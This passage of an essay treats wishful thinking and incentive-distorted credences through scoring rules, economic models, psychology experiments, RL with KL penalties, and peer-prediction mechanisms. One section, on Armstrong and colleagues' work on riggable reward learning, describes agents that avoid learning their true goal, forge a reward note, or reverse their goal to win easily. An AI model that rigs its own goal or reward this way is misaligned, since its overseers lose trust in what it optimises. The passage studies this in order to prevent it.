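| 0.50 | 0.100 | 0.7500 | 0.8500 |

Raising her credence from 0.30 to 0.31 adds 0.002 in hope and lowers her score by 0.0001, so the gain is twenty times the loss. The gain is first-order (proportional to the distortion), while the loss is second-order (proportional to the distortion squared) and therefore tiny when the distortion is small. The step from 0.39 to 0.40 still adds 0.002 but lowers her score by 0.0019, and any further step loses more than it gains. Because the loss starts out so small, any v with a slope at p will pull the credence at least a little way from the evidence.

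The score limits the agent's credence only because the agent reports what it believes. If the geologist could be completely certain while reporting 0.3, she would get 0.2 from the belief and 0.79 from the score, and nothing would limit her credence.

It also matters that the agent uses its current credence, p, to calculate its expected score. If it instead used q, the credence it was about to adopt, it would maximise v(q) + 1 − q(1 − q). With v(q) = 0.2q, this is highest at q = 1, where it equals 1.2, so the geologist would become certain of oil.

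A reward for conviction pulls the credence towards whichever end is nearer. Let v(q) = k(q − ½)², with k less than 1. The same derivation gives

q − ½ = (p − ½)/(1 − k)

With k = 0.5, evidence that supports a credence of 0.3 produces a credence of 0.1. Once k reaches 0.6, the same evidence makes the agent certain that there is no oil. Evenly balanced evidence still produces a credence of one half.

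### The same report from two beliefs

A colleague of the hopeful geologist believes 0.3 and collects the bonus of 0.2r, which makes 0.4 the colleague's best report. Both geologists therefore report 0.4, and over many similar sites both average 0.78 on the quadratic score. Only the hopeful geologist is truthful, but an observer can't tell which one she is from the reports or the scores, as with the two geologists who reported 0.6.

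Other evidence might distinguish the two geologists. If each were offered a small side bet that costs 0.35 and pays 1 if there is oil, the hopeful geologist would take it and her colleague would refuse, provided neither has a stake that changes the value of money. Cancelling the bonus just before the forecast would also separate them, since the colleague would go back to reporting 0.3 and the hopeful geologist would still report 0.4. Multiplying the score by ten at that moment would lower the colleague's report to 0.31. It would not change the hopeful geologist's report unless she had known about the larger payment while her belief was forming.

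Subtracting 0.1 from the report gives the probability that the evidence supports in both cases, but it gives the forecaster's credence only for the colleague, because the hopeful geologist's credence is 0.4.

### Balancing comfort against mistakes

Economists had analysed chosen beliefs before anyone connected them with scoring rules. George Akerlof and William Dickens published an early model in *The Economic Consequences of Cognitive Dissonance* in 1982. As Caplin and Leahy summarise it, someone who takes a job in a hazardous industry may then play down the chance of an accident, because fear makes her unhappy, but she may do without safety equipment as a result. She uses the true probabilities to choose the belief that best balances the relief from fear against the bad decision.

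The quadratic score penalises every distortion of a credence, but a yes-or-no decision penalises only those that change the decision. For example, suppose the true chance of an accident is 0.3 and fear lowers the worker's payoff by ten times her credence. Equipment costs 2 and reduces the harm from an accident by 20, so she buys it if her credence is above 0.1. Lowering her credence from 0.3 to just above 0.1 raises her payoff by about 2, because she feels less fear and still buys the equipment. Lowering it to zero would add about 1 more, but she would stop buying the equipment and lose a net 4 on average.

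Brunnermeier and Parker's *Optimal Expectations* (2005) turned the trade-off into a general theory. It defines optimal expectations as the subjective probabilities that give a person the highest average happiness over her life, where happiness at any moment includes anticipation of the future. The average uses the objective probabilities, because those determine how her life goes. Her decisions follow from her beliefs, so she can't enjoy expecting to be rich while saving as if she expected to be poor.

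Their main application is to an investor choosing a portfolio. A small change to the rational portfolio makes almost no difference to expected utility, while a small increase in optimism immediately makes the future look better. The investor is therefore optimistic about whatever she holds. In one example, a share pays 1.2 with probability 0.75 and 0.4 with probability 0.25, and everyone has the same evidence and tastes. In equilibrium, 78% of investors put the chance of the good outcome at 0.82 and buy the share, while the other 22% put it at 0.38 and bet against it. Both beliefs give the same wellbeing, and nobody holds the rational belief of 0.75.

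Apply the theory to a forecaster with no interest except her score, and assume that her utility is proportional to it. She first looks forward to the score, judging it by q, and later receives it, with outcomes that follow p. With p = 0.3, her average happiness is

½[1 − q(1 − q)] + ½[0.79 − (q − 0.3)²] = 0.85 − 0.2q

This is highest at q = 0. She becomes certain that there is no oil and truthfully says so, even though nobody has offered her a bonus or a share. She enjoys expecting a higher score, and the U-shaped curve of the expected honest score shows that confident people expect higher scores. This calculation goes beyond anything in *Optimal Expectations*, but the theory permits the belief because it lets a person rule out something possible, though not believe in something impossible.

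Caplin and Leahy object that both models seem to need a divided self. One part knows the true probabilities and picks the belief, and another part acts on the belief without knowing those probabilities. This division is hard to sustain if someone has to choose her beliefs repeatedly. Brunnermeier and Parker largely accept the division. They describe the process as hard-wired and subconscious, and suggest that a person can be seen as receiving her optimal prior once and updating it correctly from then on. She is still biased, because her prior was selected for the rewards it brings.

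### Believing without deciding to

The derivation requires only some process that tends to leave the geologist with the more rewarding credence. This process does not have to be a decision, so the derivation is compatible with the fact that nobody believes at will. If someone offered the geologist a thousand pounds to believe that there is oil, she would be unable to do it.

Selective memory could inflate her credence. Suppose she runs a second seismic test, as reliable as the first and independent of it. A favourable reading should raise her credence from 0.30 to 0.42, and an unfavourable one should lower it to 0.21. She gives a favourable reading a probability of 0.425, so her credence after the test should average 0.30. If she forgets unfavourable readings, she ends up at either 0.42 or 0.30, and her average credence is 0.35. She conditions correctly on everything she remembers and never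 decides to be optimistic. Brunnermeier and Parker mention this sort of memory as one way people could come to hold optimal expectations.

People can also judge unwelcome evidence by stricter standards. *Self-deception as self-signalling* (Mijović-Prelec and Prelec, 2010) describes a study in which the psychologist Ziva Kunda showed people a fake scientific article linking coffee to breast cancer. Women who drank a lot of coffee were especially critical of it. Such methods need evidence that leaves some room for interpretation. In *Self-deception requires vagueness*, Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer (2010) told people to track a dot as fast as they could, and told them that speed was a sign of either high or low intelligence. Across four experiments, they found self-deception only when feedback on performance was vague rather than precise.

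Training can select a learned agent's credence without the agent choosing it. The algorithm scores each forecast against the outcome, so the average score over many examples depends on p, even if no part of the agent knows p. If training also rewards an internal state that accompanies high credence, and the report stays tied to that state, the parameters with the highest total reward will produce a credence near p + v′(q)/2.

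### Hearing oneself say it

Mijović-Prelec and Prelec distinguish three levels of belief. Deep belief drives what a person does and says, but she has little direct access to it. Stated belief is what she says. Experienced belief is what she concludes from having said it, and it determines how she feels. They illustrate the difference with a doctoral student who, after half a dozen years without results, announced that she would finish her dissertation within the year.

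A geologist who takes her own words at face value comes to experience the belief she reports. If her deep belief is 0.3 and she reports 0.4, she then experiences 0.4. Her reward is v(r), which works exactly like a bonus for a higher report. She has misreported her deep belief but truthfully reported the belief she now experiences, so whether she counts as truthful depends on which of the two is her credence.

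A more self-aware person discounts what she says because she knows why she says it, but she may still be unable to stop. The student would take little comfort from saying "I will finish on schedule", but she would fully believe herself if she said "I will not", so she keeps making the optimistic statement to avoid hearing herself make the pessimistic one.

Mijović-Prelec and Prelec tested the model on 85 students at Princeton. Each student first classified 100 Korean characters, which none of them could read, as more "male-like" or "female-like". A classification earned two cents if it agreed with the majority of an earlier group. The students then went through the same characters in a new order, this time guessing the sex of each character before seeing it and classifying it again afterward. A correct guess also earned two cents. The guess gave them a stake in the second classification,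 since calling the character male would seem to prove a guess of "male" right.

The three best performers in each of two groups won 40 dollars. One group was judged on the accuracy of its second classifications, and the other on the accuracy of its guesses. For students judged on their guesses, changing a classification could not improve accuracy and could only make them feel closer to the prize, at the risk of losing two cents. The table gives the share of characters that students reclassified, calculated from the published frequencies.

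| Prize for | Reclassified when the guess contradicted the first answer | Reclassified when the guess agreed with it |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate classifications | 40% | 22% |
| Accurate guesses | 49% | 16% |

People change their minds about ambiguous shapes anyway, so the relevant measure is the difference between the columns. As a share of all trials, changes that supported a guess outnumbered changes that contradicted one by 6.6 percentage points with the classification prize and by 14.8 points with the guessing prize. In individual tests, 53% of the students offered the classification prize and 73% of those offered the guessing prize showed a statistically significant bias.

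Confidence followed the pattern the model predicts for people with different degrees of self-awareness. Among moderately biased students, confidence rose after they confirmed a guess. The most biased students confirmed 76% of their guesses, an implausibly high rate for blind guesses, and their confidence did not rise. They also answered fastest when confirming, which Mijović-Prelec and Prelec take as a sign that they were suppressing the evidence rather than re-examining it.

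Confirmation bias could also explain the 6.6 points. Someone who has just guessed "male" may look for male features because the idea is in her mind, even if she has no wish to be right. This bias explains the additional 8 points under the guessing prize less well, unless the prize also made the students think harder about their guesses.

### Shocks, losses and gains

Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024), in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, avoided this problem by not asking for a guess beforehand. In five experiments, 1,714 participants said which of two patterns they had seen and earned a bonus if they were right. One pattern carried a threat. In the first four experiments, if that pattern had appeared, participants had a one-in-three chance of an electric shock or a loss of money within about eight seconds, whatever they answered. The threat moved from one pattern to the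 other during the experiment, so a general preference for one answer could not explain the results.

Engelmann and colleagues measured wishful thinking as accuracy on harmless patterns minus accuracy on threatening ones.

| Experiment | Participants | Task | Threat | Wishful thinking, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | Tilt of one briefly flashed pattern | Electric shock | 4.1 |
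| 2 | 221 | Tilt of one briefly flashed pattern | Losing £0.10 or £5 | 16.5 |
| 3 | 426 | Overall tilt of eight patterns in a row | Losing £1 | 4.3 |
| 4 | 407 | Majority colour among 100 dots | Losing £1 | 8.5 |
| 5, losses | 300 | Tilt of one pattern | Losing £0.50 | About 14 |
| 5, gains | 300 | Tilt of one pattern | Not gaining £0.50 | About −5 |

Participants in the first four experiments correctly identified, on average, 78.1% of harmless patterns and 69.8% of threatening ones. The gap was larger for patterns that were harder to identify. Wishful thinking also varied from person to person, and people's results in one half of the trials correlated at about 0.5 with their results in the other half.

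In trials with no threat, accuracy was between the levels for harmless and threatening patterns. This suggests that the threat pushed answers in one direction, and not just that anxiety made people careless. The bias also doesn't seem to depend on people thinking that their answer controlled the loss. The 81% who knew afterwards that it did not showed 8.3 points of wishful thinking, compared with 9.7 for the rest.

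Most of these results are about people's answers, which are reports rather than credences. The first experiment came closer to measuring credences by paying people to state how confident they were, using a method that makes the truth the best reply whatever their attitude to risk. On average, they gave a 48.6% probability to having seen the shock pattern, when the true figure was 50%. A change in belief is the natural explanation, since nobody rewarded them for a comforting answer, but people who say comforting things for their own benefit, as Mijović-Prelec and Prelec describe, would produce the same figures.

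The fifth experiment offered everyone the same distribution of earnings. Half the participants started with £16 and lost £0.50 whenever the bad pattern appeared, and the other half started with nothing and gained £0.50 whenever the good one did. Wishful thinking appeared for losses but not for gains, where people were about 5 points more accurate when the pattern brought no gain. Engelmann and colleagues suggest that some people were hedging, since answering "no gain" earns the bonus exactly when the gain doesn't come. If so, the stake would have distorted their reports. Among people who described themselves as risk-seeking, the reversal was small and not statistically significant, which fits this explanation. Most earlier laboratory studies used gains and found mixed evidence of wishful thinking.

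### What payment for accuracy does

If an agent's belief is a compromise between comfort and the score, a higher payment for accuracy should bring it closer to the evidence. If the score were multiplied by m, the hopeful geologist's credence would be 0.3 + 0.1/m. Engelmann and colleagues began with a similar model, in which the distortion is the comfort gained per unit of belief, divided by the sum of the bonus and a term for the mental difficulty of departing from the evidence.

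Larger bonuses did not significantly change wishful thinking. In the second experiment, it was 16.6 points with a bonus of £0.10 and 17.0 points with £8. The first and third experiments found no significant effect either, although the third raised the bonus from £0.05 to £10. People had noticed the money, since they took longer to answer when the bonus was high and, in the experiments that asked, said they concentrated more. Those facing losses in the second experiment gave up an expected £0.87 of the £8 bonus, about ten minutes' pay on the website where they worked.

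Increasing the possible loss from £0.10 to £5 raised wishful thinking by only 2.7 points, which was not statistically significant. This counts against defending the model by supposing that distorting a belief is so mentally difficult that the bonus hardly matters, because a larger threat should then produce more wishful thinking. That defence remains possible, though, because reported anxiety rose only from 3.39 to 4.15 on a five-point scale, proportionally much less than the loss.

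In the fourth experiment, people had up to 40 seconds to look at the dots, so they could count them if they chose. The higher bonus raised overall accuracy by about 1.6 points but did not significantly reduce wishful thinking in the group as a whole. It reduced wishful thinking among the 38% who said they sometimes counted, but not among the 53% who never counted. The 9% who always counted were right 88% of the time and showed no significant wishful thinking.

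Engelmann and colleagues therefore propose a different model, in which people can distort a belief freely, but only up to a limit set by how ambiguous the evidence is. Hope would still push the geologist's credence above 0.3, but how far would depend on the quality of the survey rather than on the scoring rule. Paying her more would help only if it led her to get a better survey.

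## What a stable prior contributes

The calculation that moved the hopeful geologist from 0.3 to 0.4 used p, the credence the evidence supports, to evaluate every credence she might adopt. It could instead have used the probabilities she holds before changing her mind or those she would hold afterwards. The same change can be worth making when evaluated with one set and not with the other. The geologist calculations below are again illustrations, not published results.

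### Credences that judge themselves

The hopeful geologist becomes certain of oil, as noted earlier, if she judges each credence by the probabilities she would have if she held it. The total she maximises is then

v(q) + 1 − q(1 − q)

The second derivative of this expression is v″(q) + 2, where v″ measures how sharply v bends. Unless v bends strongly downward, the expression is convex and therefore highest at one of its ends. She would therefore go to an extreme even without the hope.

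If she can change her credence only in small steps, she may end up at the wrong extreme. With v(q) = 0.2q, the slope of the expression is 2q − 0.8, which is negative below 0.4. If she starts at 0.3, each small step down looks like an improvement, and she eventually becomes certain that the well is dry, even though she hopes for oil.

The expression also doesn't contain p, so the evidence doesn't affect where it peaks. Suppose she values an open mind so much that v(q) = −2(q − ½)². The total is then 0.75 − (q − ½)², which is highest at q = ½, so she settles on one half for every site, regardless of how promising it is.

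When the hopeful geologist judges by a fixed p, as in the original calculation, the second derivative becomes v″(q) − 2, so her curve has a single peak at 0.4. Her credence is still wrong, but it moves with the evidence and stays 0.1 above the probability the evidence supports.

### Who holds the fixed probabilities

Caplin and Leahy charge that such models divide the self, because something must first use other probabilities to select a person's beliefs. This seems to conflict with a 2006 presentation of optimal expectations, in which Brunnermeier and Parker list "no split personality" among the theory's main elements. But they mean that once a person has her beliefs, the same beliefs govern both her feelings and her actions.

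The objection is weaker when someone or something other than the believer selects the beliefs. Caplin and Leahy note that parents might choose beliefs for their children, in which case there are two selves. Training is similar, since the algorithm selects the beliefs. They built their alternative for the harder case of a single person who keeps revising her own beliefs.

### A penalty for leaving the evidence

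In their model, a person enjoys the future she expects, judged by her chosen credence, and pays a mental cost for moving away from the objective probability. Let u₁ be her payoff if the event happens and u₀ her payoff if it does not. She maximises

qu₁ + (1 − q)u₀ − (1/θ)[q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))]

The expression in square brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Caplin and Leahy use it because it reflects how easily experience would expose the chosen belief. The parameter θ is large when beliefs are easy to bend and zero when they cannot move at all. Setting the slope with respect to q to zero gives

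q/(1 − q) = exp[θ(u₁ − u₀)] × p/(1 − p)

so the odds she believes are the objective odds multiplied by an exponential of the gain. If θ(u₁ − u₀) is about 0.69, the multiplier is 2. Evidence that supports 0.3, or odds of 3 to 7, then produces odds of 6 to 7 and a credence of 0.46.

The formula leaves probabilities of 0 and 1 unchanged and has the most effect in between. When the odds double, the largest shift is from 0.41 to 0.59, so a person can think a good result is more likely than not when an objective observer thinks the opposite. Caplin and Leahy suggest this helps explain gambling.

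They also use it to explain procrastination. Suppose doing a task today gives someone a disutility of 1. If she waits until tomorrow, she is equally likely to be free, with a disutility of 0.5, or busy, with a disutility of 2, so the average is 1.25. With θ = 1, however, she believes she has an 82% chance of being free, expects a disutility of only 0.77, and puts the task off.

The person in this model uses q to evaluate everything she expects, and uses p only to calculate the penalty, which depends on how far q is from p. This removes the second self, but p still has to stay fixed. If she calculated the penalty from her most recent belief instead, her odds would double each time she reconsidered. Her credence would rise from 0.3 to 0.46, 0.63 and then 0.77, and would exceed 99% after ten rounds without any new evidence.

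A penalty can stop an agent from becoming certain without keeping her credence close to p. Suppose the hopeful geologist judges her score by q and is subject to the penalty with θ = 1. The penalty bends the total downward more strongly than the expected score bends it upward, as it does for any θ below 2, so the total has a single peak, at a credence of about 0.24. Hope alone would have raised her credence to 0.34, but she also enjoys expecting a good score, and the nearest way to expect one is to become surer that the well is dry.

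The multiplier has the same effect on odds as the ratio γ₁/γ₀ did when the geologist had a stake in the event. A report of 0.46 could therefore come from someone who believes 0.3 and values money twice as much if there is oil, or from a wishful thinker who believes 0.46. Caplin and Leahy point out more generally that their agent's choices match those of an agent with distorted utilities, and they propose combining data on choices and beliefs to tell the two apart.

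### Stable likelihoods

In a second version of the model, people distort how they read new information. Suppose the geologist's prior stays at 0.2, but after a favourable seismic reading she persuades herself that the test gives such readings at 70% of sites with oil and 30% of dry ones, when the true figures are 60% and 35%. She then applies Bayes' rule correctly, but the wrong figures give her a credence of 0.37 instead of 0.30.

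Caplin and Leahy call such people subjectively Bayesian, although their behaviour looks non-Bayesian from outside. A stable prior therefore has to fix the probability of every combination of event and evidence, not just the starting credence in oil, before the evidence arrives, so that the agent cannot decide what a reading means after seeing whether it is welcome.

### The same penalty in reinforcement learning

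Engineers who train language models by reinforcement learning often subtract a penalty for departing from the model they started with. Let π₀(y) be the starting model's probability of producing the output y, let R(y) be the reward for that output, and let β be the weight of the penalty. If training maximises the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model, the best new probabilities are proportional to

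π₀(y) exp[R(y)/β]

With two possible outputs, this is Caplin and Leahy's problem with different names. The probability of the first output replaces q, the starting model replaces the objective belief, and β is 1/θ. With more outputs, the same calculation applies to the ratio of any two outputs' probabilities.

Suppose the starting model answers the question about oil with 0.3 nine times out of ten and with 0.4 otherwise. The reward is the quadratic score plus the bonus of 0.2r, so the average reward is 0.85 for answering 0.3 and 0.86 for answering 0.4. If β is 0.01, training multiplies the odds of the higher answer by 2.7, so the model gives it 23% of the time. If β is 0.001, the model gives it more than 99.9% of the time.

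The penalty restrains what the model says but does not directly protect any credence behind the answer. The starting model may also be inaccurate. We can therefore infer little from the penalty's weight about whether the trained model has stable credences. The experiments described below address that question.

### Conservation of expected evidence

Suppose now that the geologist has a stable prior, including her likelihoods, and can change her credence only by getting evidence. She is considering the second seismic test, which would move her credence to 0.42 or 0.21. As before, her expected credence after the test is 0.30, the same as her credence now.

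For any test, an agent's expected credence in oil after seeing the result equals its present credence. The probability of a result times the credence in oil after it is the probability of that result and oil together, and adding these up over all the results gives the present probability of oil. People often call this conservation of expected evidence. It means an agent can expect a test to change its credence, but not to raise or lower it on average.

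The agent's gain from a test then depends on the shape of its reward. The table compares three rewards for the credence, and the quadratic score, at three points: before the second test, after it, and after a perfect test that settles whether there is oil.

| Reward | Now, at 0.3 | Expected after the second test | Expected after a perfect test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: 0.2q | 0.060 | 0.060 | 0.060 |
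| Convex: 0.5(q − ½)² | 0.020 | 0.026 | 0.125 |
| Concave: 0.2√q | 0.110 | 0.108 | 0.060 |
| Expected honest score: 1 − q(1 − q) | 0.790 | 0.801 | 1.000 |

A linear reward gives no reason to seek or avoid evidence, because its expected value after new evidence always equals its present value. A convex reward gives a reason to seek evidence, and a concave reward gives a reason to avoid it. The geologist with the concave reward will still take the second test if she also earns the score, since she expects to lose about 0.002 in comfort and gain 0.011 in accuracy.

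The relevant total is v(q) + 1 − q(1 − q), the same expression that led the self-judging geologist to become certain. Because it is convex, she now has a reason to commission surveys. She still wants to be certain, but only evidence can make her so, and she puts the chance that it will make her certain of oil at only 30%.

### Choosing what to find out

Eliaz and Spiegler (2004) found in *Can Anticipatory Feelings Explain Anomalous Choices of Information Sources?* that a reward for beliefs mostly cannot make someone who updates by Bayes' rule choose sources likely to tell them what they want to hear.

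Their basic result is that adding any linear function of the credence to the reward leaves every choice between sources unchanged. A geologist who longs for oil, with v(q) = 0.2q, and a rival who dreads it, with v(q) = −0.2q, are therefore both indifferent between all tests. If we add the same curved term to both rewards, the two will still rank the tests in the same order, so we cannot tell which conclusion people want by observing which evidence they seek.

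The model also rules out some familiar patterns. Consider a patient who wants the full truth when fairly sure he is healthy but avoids it when fairly sure he is ill. Let u(q) be his reward when his credence in being healthy is q. By the basic result, we can subtract a straight line from u so that it is zero at both 0 and 1. Full information always moves his credence to 0 or 1, so it is then worth zero whatever he believes now.

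Suppose his credence in being healthy is 0.01 and he likes every vaguer test at least as much as the full truth. One such test would leave him at 0.5 with probability 0.02 and at 0 otherwise. It is worth 0.02u(0.5), so u(0.5) cannot be negative. Similar tests show that u is not negative at any other credence. The full truth is therefore never better than a vaguer test, even when he is nearly sure he is healthy, which contradicts the first half of the pattern.

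Eliaz and Spiegler also rule out a newspaper reader who, whenever she thinks the left is probably correct, prefers a slightly left-biased paper to an objective one, and an objective paper to a slightly right-biased one. A more biased paper prints agreeable news more often, but a reader who knows about the bias finds each agreeable story less convincing.

The model can explain simple avoidance of information, since any concave reward produces it. Eliaz and Spiegler cite a 1998 study by Lerman and colleagues in which 46% of people who had given blood for a genetic test related to breast cancer risk declined to learn the results. But the model cannot explain an attitude to information that reverses as the prior changes. Eliaz and Spiegler consider letting the reward also depend on the prior, as it would for a manager who hates changing his mind, but they favour dropping the assumption of Bayesian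 updating. If they are right, people who choose their sources in these ways do not have credences that follow from a stable prior.

### Planning to become certain

Machines can be built to meet the assumption. In *A POMDP Extension with Belief-dependent Rewards* (2010), Araya-López, Buffet and colleagues studied planning problems in which the goal is to gain knowledge. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, describes an agent that acts without seeing the full state of the world. The agent starts with a given probability distribution over states and updates it by Bayes' rule after each action and observation.

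The reward in a POMDP ordinarily depends on the state and the action. This works for a robot that has to reach a door, but not for one that has to keep track of a hidden object. The second robot might locate the object without seeing it, by searching every other place, and no single state or action shows that it has succeeded. Araya-López and colleagues therefore let the reward depend on the agent's probabilities. One of their examples is negative entropy, which for a yes-or-no question runs from 0 at a credence of one half to 1 at certainty. For the geologist, it is 0.12 now and would average 0.16 after the second test.

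They prove that if the reward is convex in the agent's probabilities, so is the value of the best plan over any number of steps. Existing planning programs rely on this convexity because they represent the value as the upper edge of a set of flat surfaces, like the tangents to the bowl in two dimensions. They can therefore handle the new rewards with small changes. In *Monte Carlo Information-Oriented Planning*, Thomas, Hutin and Buffet (2021) later gave a method for rewards of any shape and proved that it approaches the best plan when the reward is continuous.

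These agents receive a reward for conviction much like the one that earlier pushed a credence of 0.3 down to 0.1, but it leads them to search because they can move, look and measure but cannot set a credence directly or control the update rule. If the model of the sensors is right, tampering with a sensor does not help them either. A sensor that always signals "oil" gives the same reading in every state, so Bayes' rule leaves the credence unchanged.

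### Learning that an agent can steer

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) asked when an agent that has to learn its goal can influence what that goal turns out to be. In their main example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and the answer becomes her goal. She gets a reward of 10 for succeeding as a banker and 1 for succeeding as a doctor, so she does better if the parent says "banker".

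A learning process is called unriggable if its expected result is the same whatever the agent does, and uninfluenceable if the agent is only discovering a fact about the world that is already settled. Whether the child's learning process has these properties depends on what she believes about her parents.

| The child's prior | Effect of choosing whom to ask | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Both parents say "banker" or both say "doctor", with equal probability | None | Uninfluenceable |
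| Each parent's answer is an independent coin toss | Changes the goal if they disagree, but not the odds | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Decides the goal | Riggable |

Unriggability is conservation of expected evidence applied to goals, and every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Conversely, Armstrong and colleagues prove that for any unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one with the same expected rewards, provided we may describe the world using a large enough set of possible environments.

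An agent with a riggable process may make itself worse off by every standard it could adopt. Suppose the child loses 1 point for asking her mother. She still asks her, because she would get 10 − 1 = 9 points, compared with 1 point after asking her father. But she gains nothing for the lost point, whichever career is right. Armstrong and colleagues also found an agent that refused to learn in a small simulated world. It knew that both parents would say "doctor", so it avoided them, stayed officially undecided, and went for the banker's money. It earned 4.9 by its own accounting but −0.1 by the correct goal, when it could have earned 0.9.

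An unriggable process can still be manipulated. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can reverse the goal. Either way, it has an even chance of wanting white to win, so the process is unriggable. Yet it will choose the reversal, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

One reply to worries about rigging is that the term has meaning only relative to a prior, as the table shows. If an agent has a fixed prior over the right goals and updates it correctly on what its sources say, it cannot expect, given its own beliefs, to push the result in any particular direction. But having a prior and some rule for changing it is not enough to prevent rigging. The child in the last row might start undecided between the careers and then believe whichever parent she asks. If she conditioned on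 what she knows about her parents, her mother's answer would teach her nothing, since her mother would have said "banker" anyway. The prior has to cover how the source behaves and how the agent can affect it, and even then it may be a bad prior.

Armstrong and colleagues propose making any process uninfluenceable by asking what the agent would have learned if it had followed some fixed policy. For example, an agent told to maximise the reward that someone will write on a note in an envelope an hour from now can forge the note. If it must instead maximise what someone would have written had nobody switched it on, forging the note achieves nothing. They warn that such goals have to be specified rigorously in advance, and that a process humans can modify as it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

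### Insurance at known odds

A stable prior also helps the questioner if she knows it. The geologist's choices alone could not separate her credence from the value she places on money in each outcome. Robin Hanson argues that the questioner usually wants the information behind the belief, so she only needs to recover the probability implied by a known common prior and the agent's evidence. In his game, agents insure themselves before they get that evidence, and the questioner later pays them in lottery tickets according to a proper scoring rule.

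Ordinary insurance shows the principle. Suppose everyone knows that one site in five has oil, and before the survey the geologist can buy or sell contracts that cost 0.2 and pay 1 if there is oil. Because of her shares, money is worth half as much to her if there is oil. She sells contracts, which moves money from the oil outcome to the dry one, until an extra pound is worth the same to her in both outcomes. When the favourable reading arrives, she reports 0.3 instead of 0.18 if the payment for her forecast is small.

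The insurance also removes the effect of a private prior on her report. Suppose she thinks from the start that one site in three has oil. Contracts at 0.2 look cheap to her, so she buys them until a pound is worth half as much to her if there is oil as if there is none. After the favourable reading, her credence is 0.46, or odds of 6 to 7. Because a pound is worth half as much to her if there is oil, she reports half those odds, 3 to 7, which is again 0.3. Her report is not truthful, but it is what the evidence supports given the common prior.

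If she already knows the reading when she trades, she uses it to buy contracts, and her later report is just 0.2. The report also depends on the price. At a price of 0.5, the same reading would lead to a report of 0.63, so without an agreed prior to set the price, the report partly reflects whichever price the questioner happened to choose.

### Paying for answers nobody can check

The scoring methods so far all require someone to find out whether there is oil. If nobody will ever drill, the questioner can compare one geologist's answer with another's. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed this method, called peer prediction, in 2005.

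Suppose two geologists each run the seismic test independently at the same site and report whether the reading was favourable. If the first geologist's reading is favourable, the common prior implies a 42.5% chance that the second's is too. If hers is unfavourable, the chance that the second's is favourable is 38.3%. The questioner works out the corresponding probability from her answer and pays her a quadratic score for predicting what the second geologist says. If the second geologist is honest, honesty is also the first one's best reply.

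The incentive to answer truthfully is weak, because a false answer lowers her reward by only about 0.002. If both always say "unfavourable", each earns 0.85, more than the average of 0.76 for honesty, and neither gains by deviating alone.

*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes an experiment by Gao and colleagues in which people repeatedly played a simple peer prediction game. The players soon coordinated on false answers that paid more, and people on a fixed wage were more truthful. The experiment favoured the fixed wage, because the game made collusion unusually easy and telling the truth took no effort.

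Peer prediction also fails if the two readings are unrelated. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), on using language models for research in economic theory, describes a scheme for honest grading that failed for this reason. The scheme scored each grader against a quantity independent of what the grader had seen, so a constant answer did at least as well as an honest one.

Truthful reporting here depends mostly on the common prior. Suppose the first geologist again privately thinks that one site in three has oil. After an unfavourable reading, she thinks the second geologist has a 40.9% chance of a favourable one. That is closer to 42.5% than to 38.3%, so she says "favourable" whatever her reading was. The insurance corrected for her prior, but the payment does not.

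The Bayesian truth serum, which Dražen Prelec published in 2004, still needs a common prior, but the questioner doesn't have to know it. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts how others will answer. The score rewards accurate predictions, and also answers that are more common than people predicted. A geologist with a favourable reading expects more of the others to have favourable readings than a geologist with an unfavourable one does, so she expects "favourable" to be more common than predicted. *Incentive Compatible Surveys via Posterior Probabilities* (Cvitanić, Prelec and colleagues, 2019) explains that with very many honest respondents, the scores rank people by the probability they gave to the true state of the world, even though nobody observes that state.

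Not knowing the prior limits how strongly a mechanism can favour honesty. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) proves that, for a large class of mechanisms designed without this knowledge, honesty can never earn more than every arrangement in which people swap the labels, saying "favourable" for "unfavourable" and the reverse. It also gives a mechanism under which honesty earns as much as any such swap and more than any other arrangement in which everyone follows the same strategy.

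There is little evidence that real respondents share a prior. According to *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, the truth serum makes this easy to check, but no study has reported doing so, and public data show that people often start from very different priors. Most tests of the serum tell people that honesty will earn them the most, which can work well. In a study by Weaver and Prelec, people gave away 44% of their earnings when the donation was real. When it was hypothetical, they claimed they would give 77%, but only 47% if they were told that a truth serum was scoring them. This shows that people respond to the announcement, and the result would have been the same if their priors had differed.

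*Peer Truth Serum* (2017) notes in its survey of earlier work that some schemes avoid the need for a common prior by asking for a prediction twice. The geologist with the private prior of one third predicts the second geologist's reading before and after seeing her own. Her prediction starts at 43.3%, rises if her reading is favourable, and falls to 40.9% if it is unfavourable, so the questioner can infer her reading from the direction of the change. Her prior can be unusual, but it must not change between the two questions. If hope raises her credence in oil to 0.35 after an unfavourable reading, her prediction rises to 43.8%, and the questioner wrongly records the reading as favourable.

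## Forecasts that change the chance of what they predict

So far, the geologist's forecast could not affect what the well produced. Now suppose that investors read it. A more hopeful forecast brings in more money, so the crew drills deeper and the well becomes more likely to produce. The probability she is trying to report now depends on her report, even though the report doesn't change the rock.

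### Fixed points

Let f(r) be the probability of the event once the agent has reported r, and suppose the agent knows f. It then has no single credence to state in advance, because it will believe f(0.2) if it reports 0.2 and f(0.4) if it reports 0.4. Its report is truthful if it matches the credence the agent holds afterwards:

r = f(r)

A report that satisfies this equation is a fixed point of f. Oesterheld and colleagues use fixed points as their standard of honesty, since people who act on a published forecast need it to be right after publication. A continuous f has at least one fixed point, because a curve that runs from the left side of a square to the right side must meet the diagonal. If the absolute value of f's slope never exceeds some constant less than 1, there is exactly one fixed point.

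Otherwise there may be several. In the bank-run example, a newspaper's AI publishes a probability r that a bank will suffer a run, and the probability then becomes

f(r) = r − 1.5(r − 0.1)(r − 0.6)(r − 0.9)

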